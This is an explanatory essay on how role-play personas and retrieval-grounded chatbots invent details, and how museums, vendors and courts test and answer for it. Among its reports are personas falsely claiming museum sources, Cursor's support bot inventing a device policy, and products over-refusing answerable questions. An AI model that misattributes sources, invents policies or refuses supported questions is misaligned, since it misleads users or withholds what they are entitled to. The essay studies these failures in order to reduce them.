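An actor playing Hamlet isn't lying when he says that his uncle murdered his father. A chatbot with a persona seems to be in the same position, so counting its inventions as errors may seem unfair.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes all chatbots as role-players. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character probably would. The paper compares the model to an improviser because it doesn't fix the details of its part in advance. For example, if a chatbot playing twenty questions names the object it was "thinking of" and the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A chatbot invents its persona's pets in much the same way, so it may tell one visitor about a cat and the next about a dog.

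But Shanahan and colleagues also treat the ordinary helpful assistant as a role. If playing a role excused invention, it would excuse every chatbot, including one that directs a wheelchair user to a lift that isn't there. They don't offer role play as an excuse, and they point out that a user deceived into sending somebody real money would get little consolation from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

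Hamlet's line is harmless because the audience is pretending too. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) describes storytelling as a cooperative game of make-believe, in which the storyteller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. Lewis takes this idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Visitors can't join in the pretence if they don't know which of the chatbot's sentences are part of it.

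The main objection to excusing a museum persona's invented details is that people also visit museums to learn real history. Lewis describes an understanding between author and reader that would suit a museum, in which a story may invent particular people and events but has to be right on general questions. A persona playing a striking worker could then invent a cat, but not the length of the working day. Lewis warns that such fiction spreads error when the author is mistaken. If a persona says, "We worked fourteen hours a day," the visitor can't tell whether the figure came from the archive or from the model.

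Shanahan and colleagues suggest distinguishing kinds of false statement by checking whether a chatbot's answers are consistent. Varied answers suggest invention, while steady ones suggest false information stored in the weights, which they compare to a person saying something false in good faith. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it will reveal the deception by telling different people different things. They are discussing models without fine-tuning, so finished products may behave differently. The check helps explain where a false statement came from, but a museum can't use it to judge whether the statement matters. If a cat becomes a dog between answers, the inconsistency does no harm, but a chatbot that consistently describes the same nonexistent solo misleads everyone who asks about it.

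### Three striking workers in Copenhagen

In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) wrote prompts for three personas for the mannequin at the Workers Museum, all working-class men in the middle of a demonstration. Each persona had to answer from the museum's materials on the early Danish labour movement, but the prompts gave different instructions for when the materials had no answer.

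| Persona | Instruction for questions the materials don't cover |
|---|---|
| Lars | Give a standard reply that he knows nothing about it, and invite another question |
| Jørgen | Steer the conversation to a related topic that the materials do cover |
| Erik | None |

Ten people tried talking to the mannequins. Eight were aged 12 to 28, and two worked in the museum's education team. A researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT and used its read-aloud function to play the answers.

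The personas received 108 questions. Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors in the transcripts, but 10 cases where a persona departed from its instructions. In several sessions, a persona said that its information came from the museum's sources when the sources didn't contain it.

The absence of factual errors is only limited reassurance, because participants mostly asked about the men's opinions, feelings and everyday lives. Erik is fictional, so no record can contradict what he says about his favourite food. The count also seems to leave out false statements about the sources, which are real documents. These may be the most harmful inventions in the study, because a visitor who rightly treats Erik's stories as make-believe could still take a remark about the museum's archive seriously.

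Most participants preferred Erik, whose answers were livelier. Lars frustrated people by repeating his standard reply to everyday questions. Before the conversations, the two museum employees had stressed the risk of misinformation, but they also much preferred Erik once they started talking. The study had ten participants, recruited through the researchers' own networks, so it can't show what museum visitors want in general. Still, Engstrøm and Løvlie mention a similar problem at a major European art museum, where retrieval restricted a chatbot playing an artist to so few questions that a critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless".

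In a second round, three 14-year-old girls talked to two new personas. Mads had historical materials and a novel, and was prompted to base his answers on the life of the novel's main character. Jens had only factual articles. Asked about his childhood, Mads described growing up in Sweden with his father after his mother's death, while Jens gave a general account of poverty and cramped apartments. The girl who asked preferred Mads's answer because it was more personal.

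But the girls generally couldn't say clearly how the two personas' answers differed. Engstrøm and Løvlie think this was because Jens sometimes invented personal details too, such as children and a family life. The other persona's family came from a novel, so neither family came from the historical record. The two personas departed from their instructions in 5 of 38 answers. Three girls are too few to settle the question, but the result supports the objection that visitors can't tell which details have a source.

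A museum could avoid some of this by writing the backstory itself. Staff could decide on details that suit the period, such as what Erik likes to eat and whether he keeps a dog, and add them to the knowledge base, labelled as fictional. Erik could then give every visitor the same answers. The chatbot would still need a rule for questions that staff hadn't anticipated.

Engstrøm and Løvlie suggest making the fiction obvious instead. For the National Museum of Denmark, their students designed a Viking sorceress who told visitors' fortunes, and hardly anyone would mistake a fortune for a historical fact. Another of their ideas is a factory owner who defends the terrible conditions in his factory so that visitors argue with him.

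The factory owner resembles a case that puzzled Lewis, a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts that he is the best at everything. Listeners are meant to understand that, in the song's story, Dave is lying. The factory owner works the same way only if visitors recognise his claims as false. A teenager who knows little about the 19th century might believe him when he says his workers were well paid, so the exhibition would have to give the correct figures elsewhere.

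### Speaking for a real person

Erik represents a group of workers, but many museum personas are real people. When a chatbot speaks as a real historical figure, even a small invented detail, such as a pet cat, is a false claim about that person's life.

*Extending Digital Narrative with AI, Games, Chatbots, and XR* (Harder, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American actress and inventor, that Lina Harder tested at an exhibition in Bergen in 2024. Visitors entered an imaginary Hollywood café set in 1951 and chatted with "Hedy" for five minutes in English or German. Sixty-four prompts gave GPT-4o mini her biography, inventions, quotations and tone of voice.

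The chatbot still invented details that contradicted those prompts. In one recorded reply it also placed her 1933 film *Ecstasy* in the 1940s. This is a worse failure than the solo, because the prompt gave the correct date. Some visitors liked the persona's charm, including its habit of calling them "darling". Others complained about shallow or repetitive answers and about references to smartphones, which didn't exist in 1951.

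Harder and colleagues compare it with *Marbles of Remembrance*, a 2018 chatbot about Jewish children persecuted by the Nazis. The Arolsen Archives and the company fabular.ai built it from the records of the International Tracing Service. Users could ask about a child's life, see registration cards and addresses, and follow tours of Berlin's Stolpersteine, small brass-plated memorials in the pavement outside victims' last freely chosen homes. Software matched each question to an answer that the makers had prepared and tied to archival sources.

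Such a system can't invent a detail, although it can presumably match a question to the wrong answer. Its conversation was also less flexible and less fluent. That trade-off seems clearly justified here, since a made-up memory attributed to a murdered child would be indefensible however lively it was. The choice is harder for a Hedy Lamarr chatbot, but a museum could still use prepared answers for the facts of her life and leave only greetings and small talk to the model.

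### Knowing too much for the role

The smartphone in Lamarr's café is an example of character hallucination. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a persona that shows knowledge its character couldn't have. For example, a chatbot playing an ancient Roman should be confused if somebody asks how to write a Python program. Answering with a correct program would be a character hallucination, even though nothing in it is false.

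To prevent this, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model separately for each of nine characters, using between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes from each character's life. For each character, fewer than 100 "protective scenes" showed someone pressing the character about things they couldn't know and the character responding with bewilderment. When asked for a sorting program, the model playing Beethoven answered in Python if it had been trained without these scenes, but replied that it didn't understand the question if it had been trained with them.

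The method did nothing to stop ordinary invention and may have encouraged it. ChatGPT had written the scenes by expanding facts from Wikipedia with what Shao and colleagues call "manufactured details". When they asked the finished Beethoven chatbot about his parents, it said that his mother had supported him in his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. She had died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues thought this inaccurate answer was more like a real person's than the answers from rival models.

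*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked characters' answers against film scripts and plays. Its method, RoleFact, splits a draft answer into small claims and keeps those that the retrieved parts of the script support. For each remaining claim, RoleFact prompts the model several times to judge whether the claim fits the story, and keeps the claim if at least 60% of the answers are yes. The model then rewrites the draft without the rejected claims. When someone asked a chatbot playing Anakin from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*, the uncorrected answer acknowledged the friendship, while RoleFact's version denied it.

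The table compares three versions of GPT-3.5. The first two columns come from questions designed to mislead the character, and the last is the average human rating for speaking style, out of seven.

| Version | Claims that were supported | Supported claims per answer | Speaking style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Only claims found in the retrieved script | 65% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
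| RoleFact | 72% | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The strict version was less informative and sounded less like the character, much as Lars did in Copenhagen. RoleFact did better by letting the model use what it learned in training, but that works because the training covered *Star Wars*. For an unpublished production, the model would be judging its own guesses. In one test, RoleFact also reduced statements about events that hadn't yet happened in the story from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 answers.

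In *CHARM* (September 2026), Han, Park and colleagues examined whether models fail to notice the limits of a character's knowledge or notice them and answer anyway. They tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked each persona whether it knew of something outside its time or fictional world. Separately, they asked a factual question about the same thing, for which the correct choice was "I cannot answer that question" or a similar reply.

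| Model | Said the character wouldn't know | Declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the main problem is acting on a limit rather than recognising it. The gap is large for most of the models, but their scores in the first column may be too high. The right answer to those questions was always "no", so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%. Multiple-choice questions may also lead a model to pick an answer that it wouldn't give in conversation.

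Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, let the models speak freely. This experiment is also closer to retrieval, because the knowledge that the character shouldn't have is in the prompt. In one of 480 scenes, two mechanics talk about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. They speak Spanish, a language that the character listening nearby doesn't know. A companion then asks the character what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which lets Zhang separate leaks from lucky guesses:

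net use = share of replies that name the scene's own hidden fact − share that name the twin's

Across 11 models with downloadable weights, net use was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 points for speech it couldn't hear. One model described inaudible speech as "some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Yet when Zhang asked directly, most of the models correctly said what the character could hear and understand.

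Five of six commercial models did much better, with net use of at most 9 points. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points for speech in an unknown language, but a higher reasoning setting cut that to 3. But changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech, and a combination of changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. A museum that has tested a persona should therefore test it again after rearranging its prompt, even if the facts stay the same.

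Zhang found that giving the model only what the character could observe was more reliable than telling it what to ignore. This stopped the leaks without hiding anything the character was allowed to mention. The dance company could do the same by marking each passage of its synopsis with the act it describes. If a visitor talks to the character as she is in the first act, the search would leave out passages about the second, so she couldn't reveal that her brother is going to leave.

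However, a filter on the passages can't remove what the model learned in training. It would keep the plot of a new production secret, but a chatbot playing Giselle could still give away her ending, and one playing a 19th-century worker on strike could still mention who won the Second World War.

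## Testing and correcting a chatbot in public use

An invented answer looks like any other in a chatbot's log, so an institution that wants to know how often its chatbot invents details needs test questions that staff already know the answers to.

### Questions with no answer in the documents

A canary question asks for something the testers know is missing from the knowledge base. The only right response is to decline, so testers can grade the chatbot without researching the answer. "What does she dance in the second act?" is a canary question for the dance company's chatbot, as long as nobody has written the steps down.

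In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used canaries to compare three commercial retrieval products. The team took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set, found a web page for each, and uploaded the same 1,000 pages to services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. For 18 questions, the page did not contain the answer. The team did not fill those gaps and used these questions as the canaries. Each product answered the full set three times, giving 54 canary trials per product. Three judge models from different developers graded the answers without knowing which product had written them.

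| Product | Model | Correct when it answered | Declined, all questions | Canary trials answered | Canary answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% (9) | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% (12) | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% (53) | 33 |

Retrieval made the biggest difference. Without documents, only 34% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct. But accuracy hardly varied among the three products, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that Google's product answered almost every question its documents couldn't support.

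Do Rosario and colleagues also calculated an overall score in which a wrong answer loses four points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. They counted every answered canary as wrong. OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767. Google's came second despite its canary results because canaries made up less than 2% of the questions. The Warsaw log showed that visitors to a public chatbot ask about information it lacks far more often than that. If a fifth of the questions had been canaries and each product had behaved as it did in the test, the scores would have been about 0.54 for OpenAI's, 0.50 for CustomGPT.ai's and −0.08 for Google's.

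### When the answer to a canary is correct

Google's product answered 33 of its 53 canary trials correctly, but Do Rosario and colleagues counted all 53 as violations. The answers can't have come from the documents, so they must have come from the model's parametric knowledge. A product that uses this knowledge to answer questions about well-documented facts will probably also use it for questions about a company's private documents, which it doesn't cover. The researchers call this a hypothesis because all their questions were about public facts.

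One objection is that visitors may want an answer even when it isn't in the knowledge base. Someone who asks a museum's chatbot when a painter was born would rather have the date than an explanation of what the knowledge base contains. Joren and colleagues likewise counted such answers as successes.

However, the results weaken the objection. The other 20 of those 53 answers (38%) were wrong, compared with about 2% of answers to questions that the documents covered. Even if every correct canary answer had earned a full point, the average score for answering would have been about −0.9. If a chatbot labels its answers from general knowledge, testers can grade them separately from those that appear to be the museum's own information.

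### How far to trust the comparison

Eighteen canary questions is a very small sample, and asking each one three times adds little information because the products mostly behaved the same way each time. The published range for CustomGPT.ai's rate, 9% to 29%, treats the 54 trials as separate questions. Counting only the 18 distinct questions would widen the range to roughly 6% to 39%. The gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance, but CustomGPT.ai's and OpenAI's results differ by the equivalent of one question.

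All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest canary rate. They disclose this and have published every answer and every judge's vote. Their product came last of the three on the main score. OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to stay within the knowledge base, with wording for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product didn't, because its platform doesn't accept an instruction with each question. The three researchers argue that this put their product at a disadvantage. It probably did, unless the platform has similar instructions built in.

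The team switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and tested Google's smaller Flash model instead of Pro because of a usage limit. The figures describe three configurations from the summer of 2026, and newer models have since come out, so a company choosing a product today should run its own canaries.

Good canary questions are closely related to the documents because, as Chen and colleagues found with their test sets, questions on unrelated subjects are too easy to recognise as unanswerable. The dance company might ask who taught the character's role to the understudy, or what colour her shoes are, after checking that no document mentions either. It also needs many such questions. If a chatbot correctly declines all of 18 different canaries, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it correctly declines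 all of 100, that limit falls to about 3%.

### Finding where the fact was lost

Canaries reveal only one kind of failure. When a visitor reports a bad answer, the correct fact may have been in the knowledge base. To find out what went wrong, staff need to see the passages that the search supplied for that answer, so the system has to record them. Buyers should check before purchase that staff can see these records, because not every product makes them available.

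| What happened to the fact | How staff can tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't in the knowledge base | Nobody can find it in the documents by hand | Write it down, or make sure the chatbot declines |
| The search missed it | A document contains it, but the recorded passages don't | Repair the search, or the way the document is worded or divided |
| The model didn't use it | The passages contain it, but the answer omits it or gets it wrong | Supply fewer passages, reorder them or change the model |
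| A cautious rule withheld it | The passages contain it, but the chatbot declined | Loosen the rule, then run the canaries again |

London Museum found a search failure while testing Clio, a chatbot that answers questions about its collections. The museum's database lists some people surname first and others surname last, and the search treated the two forms as different people. In *London Museum's Conversational Search* (Thomas), the museum's head of digital innovation explains that the next version will also look names up in the database's structured list of people. Dates caused similar trouble because a record for an object from the 1780s might call it Georgian, Hanoverian or 18th-century.

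A system that searches only once can't recover from such a miss. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of systems that search repeatedly, that the quality of a single search depends entirely on the visitor's first wording, which is often vague. They also note that models frequently ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input. Staff can test for this by giving the model the question with only the right passage. If the answer is now correct, the other passages were interfering. If it is still wrong, the model is misreading the text, and a better search won't help.

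Over-refusal is hard to diagnose. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the documents did contain the answer, and in 258 of those cases it gave no citations. From this, Do Rosario and colleagues infer that the search found nothing and that the product was right to decline. But a refusal has nothing to cite, so the citations could be missing because the product declined, not because the search found nothing. If the inference is correct, the search still failed on nearly 9% of the questions that the documents could answer.

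Citations don't show that an answer is right, either. On questions the documents covered, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's wrong answers had passages attached.

If the document itself is wrong, like the programme note with the old running time, someone has to correct every copy.

### Repairing the answer about the solo

A dancer from the company complains about the chatbot's answer on the slow solo. None of the three retrieved passages in the log describes a dance, and a manual search of the archive finds no description either. The knowledge base lacks the information, so a better search would not have helped. The chatbot also failed to decline to answer, which is a separate fault and needs its own fix.

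To fill the gap, the choreographer could write a few sentences about what the character dances in each act. The note should name the production and give a date, because choreography changes. Staff then ask the original question again in several wordings, since the search may find the new note for some and miss it for others. Once the chatbot can answer the question, the company needs a new canary question.

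The new note corrects only the answers it covers. The next visitor may ask what the brother dances, and the chatbot will invent an answer to that too unless the company has also strengthened the instruction or added a check on the evidence.

If the choreographer prefers to keep the dance a surprise, the company can add a sentence to the knowledge base stating that it doesn't publish descriptions of its choreography. The chatbot can then base its refusal on that sentence and cite it, even in a system that requires a source for every statement.

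### Keeping watch after the launch

London Museum launched Clio in July 2025, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the previous year. Before the launch, the museum held three rounds of user testing, with curators and data specialists in one group and non-specialists in another, and adjusted the prompts after each round. The museum now stores anonymised conversations for up to 90 days and reviews them regularly.

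Such a log is most useful for finding the questions the chatbot declined. If 30 people have asked who composed the music, somebody should add the composer's name. But this only works for questions the chatbot recognises as unanswerable. The slow solo, for example, would be logged as a successful answer. So staff also have to read a sample of ordinary answers, perhaps starting with those an automatic detector flags, although many flags will be false alarms. A museum that deletes its logs after 90 days should first copy the failures, without personal details, into a permanent set of test questions.

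That set should also include canaries and some ordinary questions that the chatbot answers well. Staff can rerun it whenever the model, prompt or documents change. Thomas writes that refining a chatbot can get "a bit whack-a-mole", because a small adjustment in one place may do a lot of damage elsewhere. One run isn't quite enough, since 1–3% of outcomes in the study by Do Rosario and colleagues changed between identical repeats. Their trial runs also exposed faults in the test itself, including a program meant to recognise refusals that was failing silently and would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer.

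Some questions shouldn't go to the chatbot. In *Introducing our conversational search agent* (Thomas, 2025), the museum advises visitors to look up its policies with the ordinary site search, because a conversational search paraphrases and might change the meaning. It recommends the collections search for questions about how many objects of a certain kind it owns. This advice is sensible, but it only helps visitors who read it. A chatbot could also recognise such questions and send visitors to the right page, or pass them to staff when the answer affects their money or safety. Staff should receive the whole conversation so that the visitor doesn't have to start again.

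The museum is less careful when it claims that Clio uses only the museum's own data, "ensuring the answers you get are always credible". Thomas explains elsewhere that the underlying model was trained on a broad range of material and that the museum only restricts what it supplies as context. The museum also warns on its page that a question about the point of museums is likely to get an existential answer that may not represent the museum's views, and such an answer presumably doesn't come from the object records.

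Neither account gives Clio's error rate before or after the adjustments. We found no museum or company chatbot with published error rates from both before and after such repairs, so the case for this routine rests mostly on common sense.

### Legal research tools sold as reliable

The most thorough independent test of grounded chatbots in commercial use comes from law, where vendors had made strong promises about hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. Its rival LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

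In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. They had registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results. The questions covered general research, differences between courts or over time, simple facts about cases, and false premises. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

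The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citations. A fourth person checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
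|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, but the claims that they were nearly perfect were wrong. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, both owned by Thomson Reuters, also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI but gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those contained a hallucination.

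One question tested whether Lexis+ AI would invent details by asking about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case that another judge had decided. Its citation linked to a genuine document, so the answer was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the cited document existed.

In most of the published examples, unlike the solo, the tool had a relevant document but misread it, for example by presenting one side's argument as the court's decision. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) traces the likely causes by comparing the answers with the documents retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. LexisNexis would therefore have gained more from improving its search, while Thomson Reuters, which makes Westlaw,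 would have gained more from a model that interpreted documents more accurately. A test made up entirely of canaries would have missed most of these errors.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that a safeguard suppressed citations to overruled cases but left in the claims that came from them. This may have made some errors harder to find.

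The first version of the study left out Westlaw's main AI tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said the team had asked for access three times without success. Thomson Reuters provided access after the results came out, and the tool then had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and don't present their figures as the error rate for everyday use.

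The results are also old. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study, and no published study appears to have rerun the same questions on current versions. The closest thing to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which used a different set of 200 questions. Three specialist tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. On an overall score that also counted sources and presentation, all four beat a group of lawyers working without AI.

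But neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI was among the four. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. The grading was also generous, since ChatGPT could earn partial marks for answering from its own knowledge when it couldn't find a judgment.

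Errors from these products still reach the courts. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision by an American appeal court about mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions another federal case, from October, in which someone admitted filing claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), most earlier incidents involved general consumer chatbots, so the total is weak evidence about specialist tools.

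### Who is responsible for a false answer

Lawyers are responsible for the false citations they file, but a customer who trusts a company's chatbot is in a different position, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page linked from the same answer, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying and did not get a refund.

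Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another, so a link to the correct policy didn't excuse the wrong answer.

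The ruling doesn't establish how the chatbot worked, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about that. Articles such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless present the case as one of AI confabulation. Moffatt's conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind that selects from prepared answers. In that case, someone at the airline or a supplier wrote the false sentence. The case is very weak evidence about what language models do, though it is good evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes. Business Law Today points out that the ruling isn't a court decision.

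A clearer example of invention came from Cursor, an AI coding tool, in April 2025. The program logged some users out when they switched computers. When they asked customer support why, an AI system that signed its emails "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy. After users began cancelling their subscriptions, the company's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said that it would label AI-written support emails. The users' problem was real but had no documented explanation, and the system invented a rule that would have explained it. Cursor didn't publish enough about the system to show whether it had searched any documents before replying.

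The 2026 rulings closest to these cases concern AI companies rather than organisations that use a chatbot to answer on their behalf. On 9 June, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a summary had linked two publishers to scams, a connection none of its cited sources made. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google planned to appeal, according to *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* (Texas Guardian).

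Heaton concludes from a German court's decision about a search engine that any business is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. The court's reasoning could well extend that far, because a grounded chatbot also writes new sentences from retrieved sources. But one court's decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere.

A Chinese court reached a different result. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) describes a case in which a chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the student's claim. It held that the promise didn't bind the company behind the chatbot, that the company had given warnings and taken precautions against hallucination, and that the student had suffered no actual harm.

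The Canadian and Chinese decisions had different outcomes, but both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care and whether the customer had lost anything. Moffatt had lost several hundred dollars, and Air Canada offered no evidence about its chatbot. A company that keeps records of its canary tests and repairs would have at least some evidence of care, although neither decision establishes how much testing is enough. For the dance company, wrong answers about refunds and wheelchair access are a greater legal risk than wrong answers about the solo, because a visitor who relies on them could lose money.
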